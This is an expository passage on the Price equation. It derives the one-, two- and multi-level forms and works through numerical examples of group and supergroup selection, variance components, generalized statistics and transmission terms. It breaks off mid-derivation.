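# The Price Equation Across Three or More Nested Levels

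## The Price equation with one and two levels

The Price equation gives the change in the average of some measured property between a population and its descendants. It splits the change into two parts. One arises because some members of the first population leave more descendants than others, and the other because descendants can differ from their ancestors. Biologists mostly apply the equation to evolution, where the property may be the length of a bone or the frequency of a gene. The algebra is not specific to biology, however, and Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, lists uses in epidemiology, community ecology, cosmology and information theory.

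Many populations are divided into groups, such as bees in colonies or people in villages. For these populations, a two-level version of the equation separates the effect of differences among groups from the effect of differences among individuals within each group. Biologists had argued for decades over whether competition among groups could spread behaviour that harms the individuals who perform it, and this version let them add the two effects together.

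George Price had been a chemist and then an engineer at IBM, and had no training in genetics when he moved to the Galton Laboratory in London in 1967. He announced the equation in a two-page *Nature* paper, *Selection and Covariance* (Price, 1970), which he described as a preliminary communication. *George Price's Contributions to Evolutionary Genetics* (Frank, 1995) describes how Robertson in 1966 and Li in 1967 had each already found the part of the equation that deals with unequal numbers of descendants. Price added the second part, which made the approximation exact.

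### Traits, fitness and descent

We want to follow the average of a *trait*, z, in a population between two times. Each individual in the earlier population has a value of z and a *fitness*, w, which is how much it contributes to the later population relative to its present size. For a single organism, w is usually the number of its offspring. A bar marks an average and Δ marks a change, so Δz̄ is the change in the average trait.

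The formula also uses *covariance*, a measure of whether two quantities go up and down together. It is the average over all individuals of (w − w̄)(z − z̄), the individual's difference from the average fitness times its difference from the average trait value. Covariance is positive if individuals with high trait values tend to have high fitness, negative if they tend to have low fitness, and zero if there is no overall tendency either way. It also equals the average of wz minus the product w̄z̄, which is often easier to calculate.

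The equation's bookkeeping is odd (Frank speaks of its "queerness"). Price sorted the members of the later population by ancestor, whereas an ordinary census would sort them by their current traits. Each descendant carries the label of exactly one member of the earlier population, whatever the descendant's own traits. Sexual species seem to break this rule because each animal has two parents, but counting successful gametes (the eggs and sperm that end up in offspring) as the descendants solves this problem.

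With the labels in place the derivation takes a few lines. Let qᵢ be individual i's share of the earlier population, which is 1/n if there are n individuals of equal weight. Its descendants make up a share qᵢwᵢ/w̄ of the later population. Their average trait is zᵢ + Δzᵢ, where Δzᵢ is the difference between them and their ancestor. So

Δz̄ = Σ qᵢ(wᵢ/w̄)(zᵢ + Δzᵢ) − Σ qᵢzᵢ

Multiplying by w̄ and collecting terms gives

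w̄Δz̄ = (Σ qᵢwᵢzᵢ − w̄z̄) + Σ qᵢwᵢΔzᵢ

The bracket is the covariance, by the shortcut above. The last sum is the average of wΔz, which statisticians write with an E for "expectation". Hence

**w̄Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(wΔz)**

The covariance is the *selection term*, the change that would occur if every descendant matched its ancestor exactly. The expectation E(wΔz) is the *transmission term*, the average difference between ancestors and their descendants, weighted by each ancestor's number of descendants. The factor w̄ on the left only corrects for growth or shrinkage of the whole population, and equals 1 when population size is constant.

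Price illustrated the equation with an example that doesn't involve genes. Suppose that students with higher IQs are more likely to pass a course, and that the course doesn't change IQ. Passing corresponds to fitness, and the covariance term gives the difference in average IQ between the students who enter and those who pass. If the course does change IQ, the second term accounts for that change.

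He also pointed out that the covariance equals the variance of the trait multiplied by the slope of the best-fitting straight line through a plot of fitness against trait. He thought this was the real use of the formula, because someone with a theory about, say, why deer shed their antlers every year can picture the plot and ask whether the slope would really differ from zero. This equality holds however badly the line fits. Gardner stresses this because critics have wrongly taken the equation to assume a linear relation between trait and fitness.

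Suppose four individuals have traits 1, 1, 0 and 0 and fitnesses 2, 1, 1 and 0, and their offspring copy them perfectly. The average trait starts at 0.5. The next generation has three members with trait 1 and one with trait 0, so the average rises to 0.75. By the formula, the average of wz is (2 + 1 + 0 + 0)/4 = 0.75, and subtracting w̄z̄ = 1 × 0.5 leaves a covariance of 0.25, which equals the whole change.

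Suppose copying is imperfect, and every offspring of a parent with trait value 1 has trait value 0.9. The selection term stays at 0.25, and the transmission term becomes (2 × −0.1 + 1 × −0.1)/4 = −0.075. The average rises by only 0.175, to 0.675, which matches a direct count of the offspring.

The fourth individual leaves no offspring, so strictly it has no Δz. Price set the value to zero by convention. Okasha and Otsuka, in *The Price equation and the causal analysis of evolutionary change*, list other possible conventions and observe that the choice does not affect this form of the equation, because the value is multiplied by a fitness of zero.

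### An identity

That derivation used only algebra and the definitions of an average, a share and a descendant, with no assumptions about nature. The result therefore holds for any two lists of numbers, provided each item in the second list is assigned to an item in the first. No observation could refute it. If the two sides failed to match in some data set, the arithmetic or the record-keeping would be wrong. Frank calls the equation a "mathematical tautology", and Okasha and Otsuka call it a "simple statistical identity".

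The size of each term does depend on the facts, and the two averages are not enough to determine it. If the four individuals instead leave exactly one offspring each, and one of the two with trait 0 has an offspring with trait 1, the population is still 1, 1, 0, 0 before and 1, 1, 1, 0 after. But fitness no longer varies, so the selection term is zero and the transmission term is (1 × 1)/4 = 0.25. A researcher who measured the population twice without tracing descent could not tell this history from the original one.

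Van Veelen and colleagues have compared the equation to an old joke in which a footballer, asked how the team will win, gives the true but unhelpful answer that it will score more goals than the other side. Gardner accepts the comparison but argues that a child who has never seen football needs to be told that the aim is to score more goals. In the same way, the equation gives a general definition of selection, which no model of a particular species could supply.

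That seems a fair defence of the equation as a definition, but it means accepting that the equation does not predict. To forecast whether a trait will spread, one needs a model or measurements that supply the fitnesses, and the equation only accounts for the change afterwards. It also cannot be applied repeatedly on its own, because it gives the next average trait but not the next covariance. Frank answers that this gap lies in the information put in, and that a model that specifies enough about the population can be carried forward, with the equation holding at each step.

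### Groups in the population

Price's 1970 paper did not cover group selection. He wrote that this required more complex mathematics, which he planned to publish later, and he did so in 1972 in *Extension of covariance selection mathematics*.

Suppose the individuals live in groups. Treat each group as a unit, with a trait Z that is the average trait of its members and a fitness W that is their average fitness. The equation applies to groups as well as to anything else:

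w̄Δz̄ = Cov(W, Z) + E(WΔZ)

Here ΔZ compares a group's members with all of their descendants, wherever those descendants now live. But a group is itself a small population, so inside each one the same equation holds again, with W in the place of w̄:

WΔZ = Cov(w, z) within the group + E(wΔz) within the group

Substituting this into the last term of the line before gives the two-level equation:

**w̄Δz̄ = Cov(W, Z) + E[Cov(w, z) within groups] + E[E(wΔz) within groups]**

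The equation now has two selection terms. The first is the covariance between fitness and trait among groups. The second is the same covariance among individuals within each group, averaged over the groups, with larger groups weighted more heavily. The remaining term is the transmission term for individuals, which is zero if copying is perfect. Okasha and Otsuka credit the two-level form to Price's 1972 paper, where Price wrote it in slightly different notation as equation A17 and called it a "two-level" equation.

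He also observed that change in a property at one level can often be read as selection at a lower level. Suppose that the proportion of helpful individuals in a village falls over a generation. The village's trait has changed, but this may be because helpful villagers had fewer children than the others, even if every child has the same trait as its parents.

The four individuals show how much depends on the grouping. Keep their traits, their fitnesses and the perfect copying, and put them into groups in three ways:

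| Groups (trait, with fitness in brackets) | Among groups | Within groups | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (2), 1 (1) and 0 (1), 0 (0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 1 (2), 0 (1) and 1 (1), 0 (0) | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1 (2), 1 (1), 0 (1) and 0 (0) alone | 0.167 | 0.083 | 0.25 |

When one group contains only 1s and the other only 0s, the trait does not vary within either group, so fitness cannot covary with it there. The group of 1s has an average fitness of 1.5 and the group of 0s has 0.5, and all of the change in the average trait comes from this difference between groups. When each 1 shares a group with a 0, the two groups have the same average trait. Their average fitnesses are still 1.5 and 0.5, but that difference does not affect the average trait, and all of the change occurs within groups. In the third arrangement, the change splits two to one between the two levels, and the group of three has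 three times the weight of the group of one.

All three rows are correct. The total is the same in each because grouping only changes how it is divided among the terms. Whether a nonzero term also indicates a cause acting at its level is a separate and much disputed question.

### Hamilton's altruists

W. D. Hamilton, who founded the modern theory of altruism among relatives in 1964, was the first to put the two-level form to significant use, in his 1975 chapter *Innate Social Aptitudes of Man*. *Hamilton on group/kin selection* (2011) reproduces the passage in which he says he started from a problem that Darwin had noticed and left open. Courage and self-sacrifice should decline within a tribe because the brave die young, yet tribes with many brave members should beat tribes with few. Price's mathematics gave Hamilton what he called a "formal separation of levels of selection", with one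 of these two tendencies in each term.

Khan goes through the model in *Innate social aptitudes of man*, a commentary that borrows the chapter's title. Organisms reproduce asexually and live in groups of n. An altruist gives up k units of fitness and adds K units in total to the fitness of the other members of its group. Let z be 1 for altruists and 0 for non-altruists, so z̄ is the proportion of altruists.

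Each extra altruist adds a net K − k to its group's total fitness, so the slope of fitness against trait among groups is K − k, which is positive when the benefit K exceeds the altruist's loss k. Within a group, an altruist is less fit than the non-altruists because it loses k and gets no share of the benefit it provides, so the slope is −k − K/(n − 1). The total effect of selection is the sum of the two slopes, each multiplied by the variance at its level.

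Hamilton first assumed that the young scatter and form new groups at random, as J. B. S. Haldane had suggested. Random groups differ by chance, and 1/n of the variance lies among them. The terms within and among groups then sum to −k z̄(1 − z̄). The benefit K drops out, so altruism declines however large K is. With groups of four, K = 3, k = 1 and half the population altruists, the term among groups is +0.125 and the term within groups is −0.375.

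So the existence of groups is not enough. Hamilton next allowed altruists to end up together more often than chance would have it, and measured this by F, the correlation between two members of the same group. As F rises, variance moves from within groups to among them. The sum becomes (FK − k) z̄(1 − z̄), and altruism spreads if

K/k > 1/F

In the numerical case, F has to exceed one third for altruists to increase. At F = 0.5 the two terms are about +0.313 and −0.188, so altruists increase.

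This result holds regardless of why altruists meet. They may be relatives who never parted, they may recognise one another, or the same gene may affect where they like to settle. Hamilton himself concluded that kinship is "just one way" to get the association that altruism needs, in a passage quoted in *Natural selection. VII. History and interpretation of kin selection theory* (Frank, 2013). He kept the term group selection for cases "where groups are clearly in evidence". He regarded his own older method, which adds up an individual's effects on its relatives, as more general because it also works for populations with no clear groups.

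The same split of variance can be used to predict sex ratios. In some insects, several mothers lay eggs in one patch, the young mate there, and only the daughters leave. A patch with fewer sons sends out more daughters, but within a patch a mother gains by producing more sons than her neighbours. Frank's 1995 paper puts these two pressures into the two-level equation and finds that the proportion of sons settles at ½(1 − V), where V is the fraction of genetic variance that lies among patches. With two unrelated mothers per patch, V is one half, so a quarter of the offspring are sons. Frank then shows that V is also the coefficient of relatedness that a kin-selection analysis would use, so both analyses predict the same sex ratio.

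Hamilton saw that the scheme could apply to levels other than individuals and groups. One level down, the covariance describes selection among individuals, and the expectation covers events among the genes within each individual, such as one gene copy getting into more than half of the gametes. In a recollection reprinted by ProSocial World (2022), Hamilton describes a telephone call with Price some months before Price's death in 1975, in which he told Price that he now had a far better grasp of group selection "acting at one level or at many".

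## Expanding the equation to three or more levels

The two-level equation covers only one of the cases Hamilton had in mind. People live in families, families in villages, and villages in districts, and unequal success at any of these levels can shift a country's average trait. We can extend the equation to a third level by repeating the substitution that produced the two-level form.

### Three levels

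The lowest units are individuals, the middle units are groups and the highest units are supergroups. Every individual belongs to exactly one group, and every group to exactly one supergroup. The fitness and trait value of individual k in group j of supergroup i are wᵢⱼₖ and zᵢⱼₖ. Their averages over the individuals in a group are wᵢⱼ and zᵢⱼ, and their averages over all individuals in a supergroup are wᵢ and zᵢ.

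Start with the supergroups as the units:

w̄Δz̄ = Cov(wᵢ, zᵢ) + E(wᵢΔzᵢ)

The last term contains wᵢΔzᵢ, which has the same form as the left side of the equation, because a supergroup is itself a population and wᵢ is its average fitness. So for the groups inside supergroup i,

wᵢΔzᵢ = Cov(wᵢⱼ, zᵢⱼ) + E(wᵢⱼΔzᵢⱼ)

where the covariance and the average run over the groups of that one supergroup. Each group is a population too, so for its members

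wᵢⱼΔzᵢⱼ = Cov(wᵢⱼₖ, zᵢⱼₖ) + E(wᵢⱼₖΔzᵢⱼₖ)

Substituting the third line into the second, and the result into the first, gives the three-level equation:

**w̄Δz̄ = Cov(wᵢ, zᵢ) + E[Cov(wᵢⱼ, zᵢⱼ)] + E[Cov(wᵢⱼₖ, zᵢⱼₖ)] + E(wᵢⱼₖΔzᵢⱼₖ)**

The first selection term compares supergroups with one another. The second compares groups that share a supergroup and averages the result over supergroups. The third compares individuals that share a group and averages over all the groups. The remaining term is the transmission term for individuals.

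As in the two-level form, all these averages weight a unit by its share of the population. If every group counts equally, whatever its size, the terms no longer add up to the total.

Many versions of the Price equation scale fitness so that its average, w̄, is 1, and then leave w̄ out. This works with one level, but fitness cannot average 1 inside every group unless all groups have the same average fitness. *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* (2025) therefore puts w̄ back before making the substitution. The paper also leaves open whether the values at its lowest level are averages over something smaller, so the expansion can always continue downwards.

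Wade (1985), in *Soft Selection, Hard Selection, Kin Selection, and Group Selection*, wrote out a three-term split for a model of individuals within families within groups. He derived it differently, starting with the difference between the average trait after selection and the average before. He then added and subtracted two intermediate averages, one that allows only for the unequal success of groups and one that also allows for the unequal success of families. This divides the total change into three steps, each equal to one of the covariances divided by w̄. Price had presented his 1972 result for groups with no migration between them, and Wade showed that the split also holds when individuals move between groups.

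### Any number of levels

Number the levels from 1 at the top to n at the bottom, and write w⁽ᵐ⁾ and z⁽ᵐ⁾ for the average fitness and average trait of a unit at level m. Then

**w̄Δz̄ = Σₘ E[Cov(w⁽ᵐ⁾, z⁽ᵐ⁾)] + E(w⁽ⁿ⁾Δz⁽ⁿ⁾)**

where the sum runs from m = 1 to n. Each covariance compares units at level m that belong to the same unit at level m − 1, and at the top it compares all the units in the population. There are n selection terms but only one transmission term, because every substitution uses up the old transmission term and leaves a new selection term and a new transmission term one level lower.

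The hierarchy need not be equally deep everywhere. A village that belongs to no district can count as a district with one village. The covariance across villages within that district is zero, so it adds nothing to the second selection term.

Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, describes the recursion in terms of labels. In the basic equation, the label i can stand for any way of sorting the members of a population. If each i is itself a set, the equation also applies to the change in that set's average, with the set's members labelled j. If each j is also a set, the equation applies again to its members, labelled k, "and so on". The labels don't have to match any real structure. One could sort people by birth month, then by the first letter of their surname, and the terms would still add up exactly.

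Frank complained in *Foundations of Social Evolution* (1998) that "there is no satisfactory notation for hierarchical expansion" and that every publication introduces its own. The inconsistent notation makes the literature harder to read than the algebra warrants. *The Mathematics of Evolution* (2022) proves a more abstract multilevel theorem with integrals in place of sums.

To help keep the terms apart, *The genetical theory of multilevel selection* (Gardner, 2015) identifies four things in each covariance: the unit that selection acts on, the arena within which units compete, the character that changes, and the target, or measure of success. Gardner applies the scheme to two levels, but it extends directly to more. In the middle term of the three-level equation, the unit is the group, the arena is one supergroup, the character is the group's average trait, and the target is its average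 fitness. Gardner avoids calling the lowest term "individual selection" because that name would fit the covariance over the whole population equally well. "Selection within groups" is a clearer name.

### Sixteen individuals

Consider a population of 16 individuals in four groups of four. Groups A1 and A2 form supergroup A, and B1 and B2 form supergroup B. Some individuals are cooperators (z = 1) and the others are defectors (z = 0), and all offspring copy their parents.

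| Group | Cooperators (fitness) | Defectors (fitness) | Average fitness | Share of cooperators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 3 (1.1) | 1 (1.5) | 1.2 | 0.75 |
| A2 | 1 (0.5) | 3 (0.9) | 0.8 | 0.25 |
| B1 | 2 (1.3) | 2 (1.7) | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| B2 | none | 4 (1.1) | 1.1 | 0 |

An individual's fitness starts at 0.6 in supergroup A and 1.1 in supergroup B. Each cooperator adds 0.3 to the fitness of every member of its group, including itself, and subtracts 0.4 from its own. Each individual in the table can represent ten identical ones, so a fitness of 1.1 means that the ten leave 11 offspring.

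Supergroup A has an average fitness of 1.0 and a cooperator share of 0.5. Supergroup B has an average fitness of 1.3 and a cooperator share of 0.25. The whole population has an average fitness of 1.15 and a cooperator share of 0.375.

The top term is the covariance among supergroups. A's fitness is 0.15 below average and its trait value is 0.125 above average, while B deviates by the same amounts in the opposite directions. The two deviations multiply to −0.01875 for each supergroup, so the covariance is also −0.01875.

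Within supergroup A, group A1 is above A's averages by 0.2 in fitness and 0.25 in trait value, and A2 is below them by the same amounts. The covariance is 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05. The two groups in B differ from B's averages by the same amounts, so the covariance there is also 0.05, and the middle term is +0.05.

In every mixed group, a cooperator's fitness is 0.4 lower than a defector's. With two types, the covariance is this difference times the product of the two types' shares. That gives −0.4 × 0.75 × 0.25 = −0.075 in A1, the same in A2, and −0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5 = −0.1 in B1. Everyone in B2 is a defector, so its covariance is zero. The average over the four groups is −0.0625.

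The three terms add up to

−0.01875 + 0.05 − 0.0625 = −0.03125

Dividing by w̄ = 1.15 gives a change of about −0.027, so the cooperator share falls from 0.375 to about 0.348. Counting offspring directly gives the same result. With ten copies of each individual, 160 parents leave 184 offspring, of which 64 are cooperators, and 64/184 is about 0.348.

Wade's intermediate averages show the same change in steps. If supergroups grew or shrank as they do in the example but kept their composition, the cooperator share would fall from 0.375 to 0.359. Letting groups within each supergroup also differ in success would raise it to 0.402. Adding the differences among individuals within groups lowers it to 0.348. The share therefore falls overall, even though the differences among groups within supergroups strongly favour cooperators.

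The signs alternate in this example because the fitnesses were chosen to produce that pattern, but the equation does not require it. Wade observes that debates about group selection have focused almost entirely on cases where selection at one level opposes selection at another. When plant and animal breeders select both among and within groups, the two covariances usually have the same sign, and selecting at both levels can be considerably more efficient than selecting at either alone.

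### How success above scales selection below

Field biologists often measure an individual's fitness relative to the average of its own group. This is enough to find out how the group's composition changes, but it does not give the group's contribution to the population as a whole. The link between the two is

Cov(wᵢⱼₖ, zᵢⱼₖ) = wᵢⱼ × Cov(wᵢⱼₖ/wᵢⱼ, zᵢⱼₖ)

which holds because wᵢⱼ is the same for every member of the group and can be taken outside the covariance. With perfect copying, the covariance on the right is the change in the group's own average trait. The equation multiplies that change by the group's fitness.

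In A1 the cooperator share falls from 0.75 to 0.6875, a loss of 0.0625. In A2 it falls from 0.25 to 0.156, a loss of 0.094. The loss is larger in A2, but A1 leaves 1.5 times as many descendants as A2. Multiplying A1's loss by 1.2 and A2's by 0.8 gives 0.075 in both cases, so the two groups lower the population's average by the same amount.

Wade builds this scaling into his notation by averaging the relative covariances over groups "after selection", meaning with weights that include each group's success. A plain average of the changes inside the four groups would give a loss of 0.0557 instead of the correct 0.0625/1.15, or 0.0543. The gap is small here but grows when groups differ widely in success.

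With three levels the weights multiply down the hierarchy. A group's fitness relative to the whole population is its supergroup's relative fitness times its own fitness relative to the supergroup:

wᵢⱼ/w̄ = (wᵢ/w̄) × (wᵢⱼ/wᵢ)

Group A1 is 20% fitter than its supergroup's average, and B1 is only about 15% fitter than its own. Selection inside B1 still gets the greater weight, 1.30 against 1.04, because supergroup B is fitter than supergroup A. The same scaling applies to the middle term, selection among groups within a supergroup. That selection raises the cooperator share by 0.05 in supergroup A and 0.038 in B, but multiplying by B's fitness of 1.3 raises B's contribution to 0.05 as well.

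The way population size is regulated can reduce a level's selection term to zero. Wade discusses *soft selection*, in which each local population ends up with a fixed size regardless of how well its members do, and *hard selection*, in which successful populations grow at the expense of others. Under soft selection, groups may differ in both average trait and productivity, but selection among them is zero because productivity does not affect their share of the next generation.

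Suppose soft selection holds for the two supergroups, so each supplies half of the next generation. The top term disappears, and the lower terms change because supergroup B no longer gets extra weight. Selection among groups now adds 0.044 to the cooperator share and selection within groups subtracts 0.057, so the share falls to 0.3625 instead of 0.348.

### Leaving out a level

Often, researchers don't know how many levels matter, or they have records for only some of them. The example shows what happens to the term for an omitted level.

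| Levels in the analysis | Among supergroups | Among groups | Among individuals | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | −0.01875 | +0.05 | −0.0625 | −0.03125 |
| Supergroups and individuals | −0.01875 | omitted | −0.0125 | −0.03125 |
| Groups and individuals | omitted | +0.03125 | −0.0625 | −0.03125 |
| Individuals only | omitted | omitted | −0.03125 | −0.03125 |

Omitting a level adds its term to that of the next level down. If a researcher ignores groups, the group term of +0.05 is added to the individual term of −0.0625 to give −0.0125, which is a comparison of individuals across a whole supergroup. If the researcher ignores supergroups, the supergroup term of −0.01875 is added to the group term of +0.05 to give +0.03125, which is a comparison of groups across the whole population.

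Both terms are negative, so someone who knows only about supergroups and individuals would conclude that cooperators lose at both levels and would miss the level where cooperation succeeds. Supergroup B is especially misleading because the advantage of B1 over B2 exactly offsets the disadvantage of cooperators inside B1, which makes selection appear absent. Its two cooperators have a fitness of 1.3, and its six defectors, four at 1.1 and two at 1.7, also average 1.3.

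An analysis that includes only groups and individuals gives a positive term for the higher level and a negative one for the lower, which looks like Hamilton's classic conflict between group and individual. It does not show that the supergroup with more cooperators did worse. The two incomplete analyses therefore give different signs for selection at their higher level, although both use the same 16 individuals and reach the correct total.

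A correct total is therefore no evidence that an analysis includes all the levels that matter. Determining which levels exist requires other evidence, such as observations of who interacts with whom or which units compete for the same resources.

### Variance splits in the same way

Selection at a level needs variation at that level. The analysis of variance, the nested expansion's counterpart in statistics, measures how much variation each level has. Frank's 2012 paper compares the Price equation to the analysis of variance in that both rewrite one total exactly as a sum of parts.

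To see why the two splits match, take one of the cooperators in group A1. Its trait is 1, which is 0.625 above the population average of 0.375. That gap has three parts: supergroup A is 0.125 above the population average, A1 is 0.25 above the average of A, and the individual is 0.25 above the average of A1. Fitness splits into three gaps in the same way. Multiplying the fitness gaps by the trait gaps and averaging over everyone gives the selection terms, because products of gaps from different levels average to zero. Multiplying the trait gaps by themselves gives the *variance components*:

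Var(z) = Var(zᵢ) + E[Var(zᵢⱼ)] + E[Var(zᵢⱼₖ)]

| Level | Selection term | Variance component | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supergroups | −0.01875 | 0.015625 | 6.7% |
| Groups within supergroups | +0.05 | 0.0625 | 26.7% |
| Individuals within groups | −0.0625 | 0.15625 | 66.7% |
| Total | −0.03125 | 0.234375 | 100% |

As in Hamilton's model, each selection term is its variance component times a slope, so selection can be strong where the component is large, but it need not be. The variance among individuals within groups is two and a half times the variance among groups within supergroups, but its selection term is only a quarter larger in magnitude.

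Omitting a level merges the variance components just as it merges the selection terms. Without groups, the variance among individuals in the same supergroup is 0.0625 + 0.15625 = 0.21875. Without supergroups, the variance among groups is 0.078125.

Hamilton's result for random groups extends to more levels. If individuals from a large population assemble at random into groups of n, and these groups into supergroups of N individuals, then on average 1/N of the variance lies among supergroups, 1/n − 1/N among groups within supergroups, and 1 − 1/n within groups. With n = 4 and N = 8, the shares are 12.5%, 12.5% and 75%. With supergroups of 1,000 individuals, the share among supergroups is only 0.1%. Selection among large high-level units therefore has very little variance to act on unless similar individuals end up in the same unit more often than they would by chance.

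### Statistics other than averages

So far everything has concerned an average, but biologists also follow quantities such as medians, harmonic means and measures of diversity. Frank and Godsoe (2020), in *The Generalized Price Equation*, extend the method to any statistic f that depends on the frequencies q of the units in a population and the values z attached to them. With a dash for the later population, they write

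Δf = [f(q′, z) − f(q, z)] + [f(q′, z′) − f(q′, z)]

The first bracket changes the frequencies and keeps the values fixed, as selection does. The second changes the values and keeps the new frequencies fixed, as transmission does. The intermediate quantity f(q′, z) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. If f is the average, the two brackets reduce to the two terms of the ordinary equation, each divided by w̄.

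The second bracket uses the new frequencies because the changes happen in finite jumps. *The Price equation program* (Frank, 2018) compares the ordinary equation to the product rule for derivatives. If the changes were infinitely small, one could multiply the change in values by either the old or the new frequencies. But when they are finite, one of the two terms must use the later state for the terms to sum to the total change.

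Frank and Godsoe's main example is 1/z̄, the reciprocal of an average. It gives the harmonic mean of a quantity y if z is set to 1/y. Harmonic means come up in models of how many organisms a mixed population can sustain, and of inbreeding when animals mate in small patches. For this statistic the generalized equation becomes

Δ(1/z̄) = −(1/(q′·z)) × [Δq·z/z̄ + q′·Δz/z̄′]

where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up. The numerators are the selection and transmission parts of the ordinary equation. To include lower levels, Frank and Godsoe expand the Δz in the last numerator with the ordinary equation, as many times as there are levels.

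In the 16-individual example, 1/z̄ is the number of individuals per cooperator. It rises by 0.208, from 2.667 to 2.875. Treating supergroups as the units and expanding the last numerator twice splits this increase into +0.121 from selection among supergroups, −0.348 from selection among groups and +0.436 from selection within groups. The signs are the reverse of the earlier ones because fewer cooperators means more individuals per cooperator.

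For such a statistic, however, the lower terms depend on the method of expansion. Taking reciprocals along the path 0.375, 0.359, 0.402, 0.348 gives steps of +0.121, −0.301 and +0.389. These also add up to 0.208, but the second and third differ from the figures above. The two methods agree for an average because a given shift has the same effect wherever it starts. The same shift changes a reciprocal more when the average is low, so researchers who use the generalized form across several levels have to state which expansion they used.

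Frank and Godsoe also apply the equation to diversity, measured as the number of equally common species that would be as diverse as the community. In one common version of the measure, a community of four equally common species scores 4, and the score falls towards 1 as one species takes over. The value attached to each species is a power of its frequency, so it changes whenever the frequency does. An earlier study by Godsoe and colleagues had split only a simpler diversity index that is an ordinary average.

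Carvajal-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Informational Model of the Holobiont*, uses a different statistic, the Jeffreys divergence, to measure change in hosts together with the microbes that live in them. The divergence is the sum of (q′ − q) log(q′/q) over all combinations of host and microbe. It equals the selection term of the Price equation when the trait is the logarithm of relative fitness. He splits it into parts for hosts, microbes and the association between them, plus a residual, and repeats the split for any number of levels.

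The association part can include changes that don't show up in averages. Suppose two equally common kinds of host and two equally common kinds of microbe are initially paired at random, and that matched pairs have fitness 1.5 and mismatched pairs 0.5. After selection, three quarters of the pairs are matched. Each kind of host and microbe is still half of its population, so a Price equation for any of these shares gives zero change. The Jeffreys divergence is 0.275, all of it in the association part.

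The drawback is the residual, which has no counterpart in the nested Price expansion. It can be positive or negative, and it is zero in this example only because the shares of hosts and microbes did not change. Carvajal-Rodríguez shows that it shrinks faster than the other parts as selection weakens. This lets him build approximate chi-squared tests for the host, microbe and association parts. Researchers can use these to test whether an apparent change in a sample is larger than expected by chance.

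## What the transmission term contains at each level

The three-level equation ends with one transmission term, for individuals. Supergroups and groups also have transmission terms, but each is expanded by the next substitution. If the expansion stops early, the remaining transmission term combines all the effects from lower levels into one number.

Biologists call the difference between a unit and its descendants, Δz, the unit's *transmission bias*. An individual's bias may come from mutation. A supergroup's bias also includes selection among its groups and among their members, so selection at these lower levels may account for most of it.

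### From supergroups down to individuals

In the 16-individual example, offspring copied their parents perfectly. Suppose instead that each offspring of a cooperator has a 10% chance of being a defector. The expected Δz is then −0.1 for every cooperator and zero for every defector. The cooperators' fitnesses add up to 6.4, so the bottom transmission term is −0.1 × 6.4/16 = −0.04.

The three selection terms stay the same, because the parents' traits and numbers of offspring have not changed. The total goes from −0.03125 to −0.07125, and the cooperator share falls to 0.313 instead of 0.348. A direct count gives the same share, because a hundred copies of each individual leave 1,840 offspring, of which 576 are cooperators.

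| Unit | Selection below it | Mutation | Transmission term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supergroup | −0.0125 | −0.04 | −0.0525 |
| Group | −0.0625 | −0.04 | −0.1025 |
| Individual | none | −0.04 | −0.04 |

The group row is larger than the supergroup row because selection among groups, at +0.05, favours cooperators and offsets part of their losses inside groups. A transmission term can therefore be small even when selection at lower levels is strong, as in supergroup B before mutation, where selection at the two lower levels cancelled out.

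Frank stresses that the transmission term covers "every possible force" outside the selection term, including lightning strikes and new food sources. It also covers learning, because an individual that survives from one time to the next counts as its own descendant, and anything it learns in between is part of its Δz. A software update in a population of programs is part of Δz for the same reason.

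The bottom term is a net figure, so its parts can cancel. If a fifth of the offspring in group B2 learned to cooperate, this would add 0.2 × 4 × 1.1/16 = 0.055 to the term. It would rise from −0.04 to +0.015, even though mutation would still remove as many cooperators as before.

Shelton and Michod (2020) point out in *Group and individual selection during evolutionary transitions in individuality* that multilevel studies often assume the bottom term is zero. In this example, with mutation and no learning, making that assumption would leave out more than half of the total change.

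Whether a process counts as selection or transmission also depends on the smallest unit in the analysis. In some yeasts, shortened mitochondrial genomes replicate faster than complete ones and spread inside a cell, even though they harm it. *Natural selection. III. Selection versus transmission and the levels of selection* (Frank 2011) gives this as an example of internal selection. The spread is transmission bias if cells are the smallest units, but it appears in a selection term if the analysis extends down to mitochondria.

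The choice of trait can also move a process into the transmission term. Birch, in *Kin Selection*, considers insect colonies in which workers help and only the queen reproduces. If the trait is helping behaviour itself, selection acts against it, because the helpers leave no offspring. The behaviour persists because the queen keeps producing offspring far more helpful than she is, which looks like a strange bias in transmission. The bias makes sense if we track genes instead, because the queen carries the genes for helping without expressing them.

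### The interaction between levels

The transmission term weights each unit's Δz by its fitness, so it depends on which units grow as well as on how they change. We can separate the two with the shortcut for covariance, the average of a product minus the product of the averages:

**E(wΔz) = Cov(w, Δz) + w̄E(Δz)**

The last part is the average change, with each unit weighted by its present size. The covariance is positive if the units that grow most have the highest Δz and negative if they have the lowest.

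In the example without mutation, supergroup A has a fitness of 1.0 and its cooperator share falls by 0.025. Supergroup B has a fitness of 1.3 and its share does not change. The average Δz is −0.0125, and multiplying it by w̄ = 1.15 gives −0.014375. The covariance between fitness and Δz is +0.001875, because the cooperator share falls only in the supergroup that grows less. These two terms sum to the −0.0125 in the table.

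This covariance is an interaction between levels because it depends on each supergroup's fitness relative to other supergroups and on its Δz, which comes from events inside it. The covariance would be zero if the two supergroups grew at the same rate or if their shares changed by the same amount.

Its sign can differ from one level to the next. Inside supergroup A, the fitter group loses a smaller share of its cooperators than the other group, which contributes +0.0031. Inside B, the fitter group loses cooperators and the other group has none, which contributes −0.0067. The group-level average is about −0.0018, opposite in sign to the supergroup-level figure.

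The interaction can also make up most of the transmission term. *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* (Godfrey-Smith 2007) describes six asexual individuals, three with height 1 and three with height 2. Five of them each leave one offspring of their own height. The sixth, a tall one, leaves four offspring of height 2 and three of height 1. Tall individuals have more offspring, and tall parents tend to have tall offspring, but the average height stays at 1.5.

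The selection term is +0.5 and the transmission term is −0.5. The average change contributes −0.143 to the transmission term, and interaction contributes the other −0.357 because the only parent whose offspring differ from it also has the most offspring.

### Which side the interaction belongs on

The standard Price equation includes the interaction in the transmission term. We can instead add it to the selection term. With z′ = z + Δz for the average trait of a unit's descendants, Cov(w, z) + Cov(w, Δz) equals Cov(w, z′), and the equation becomes

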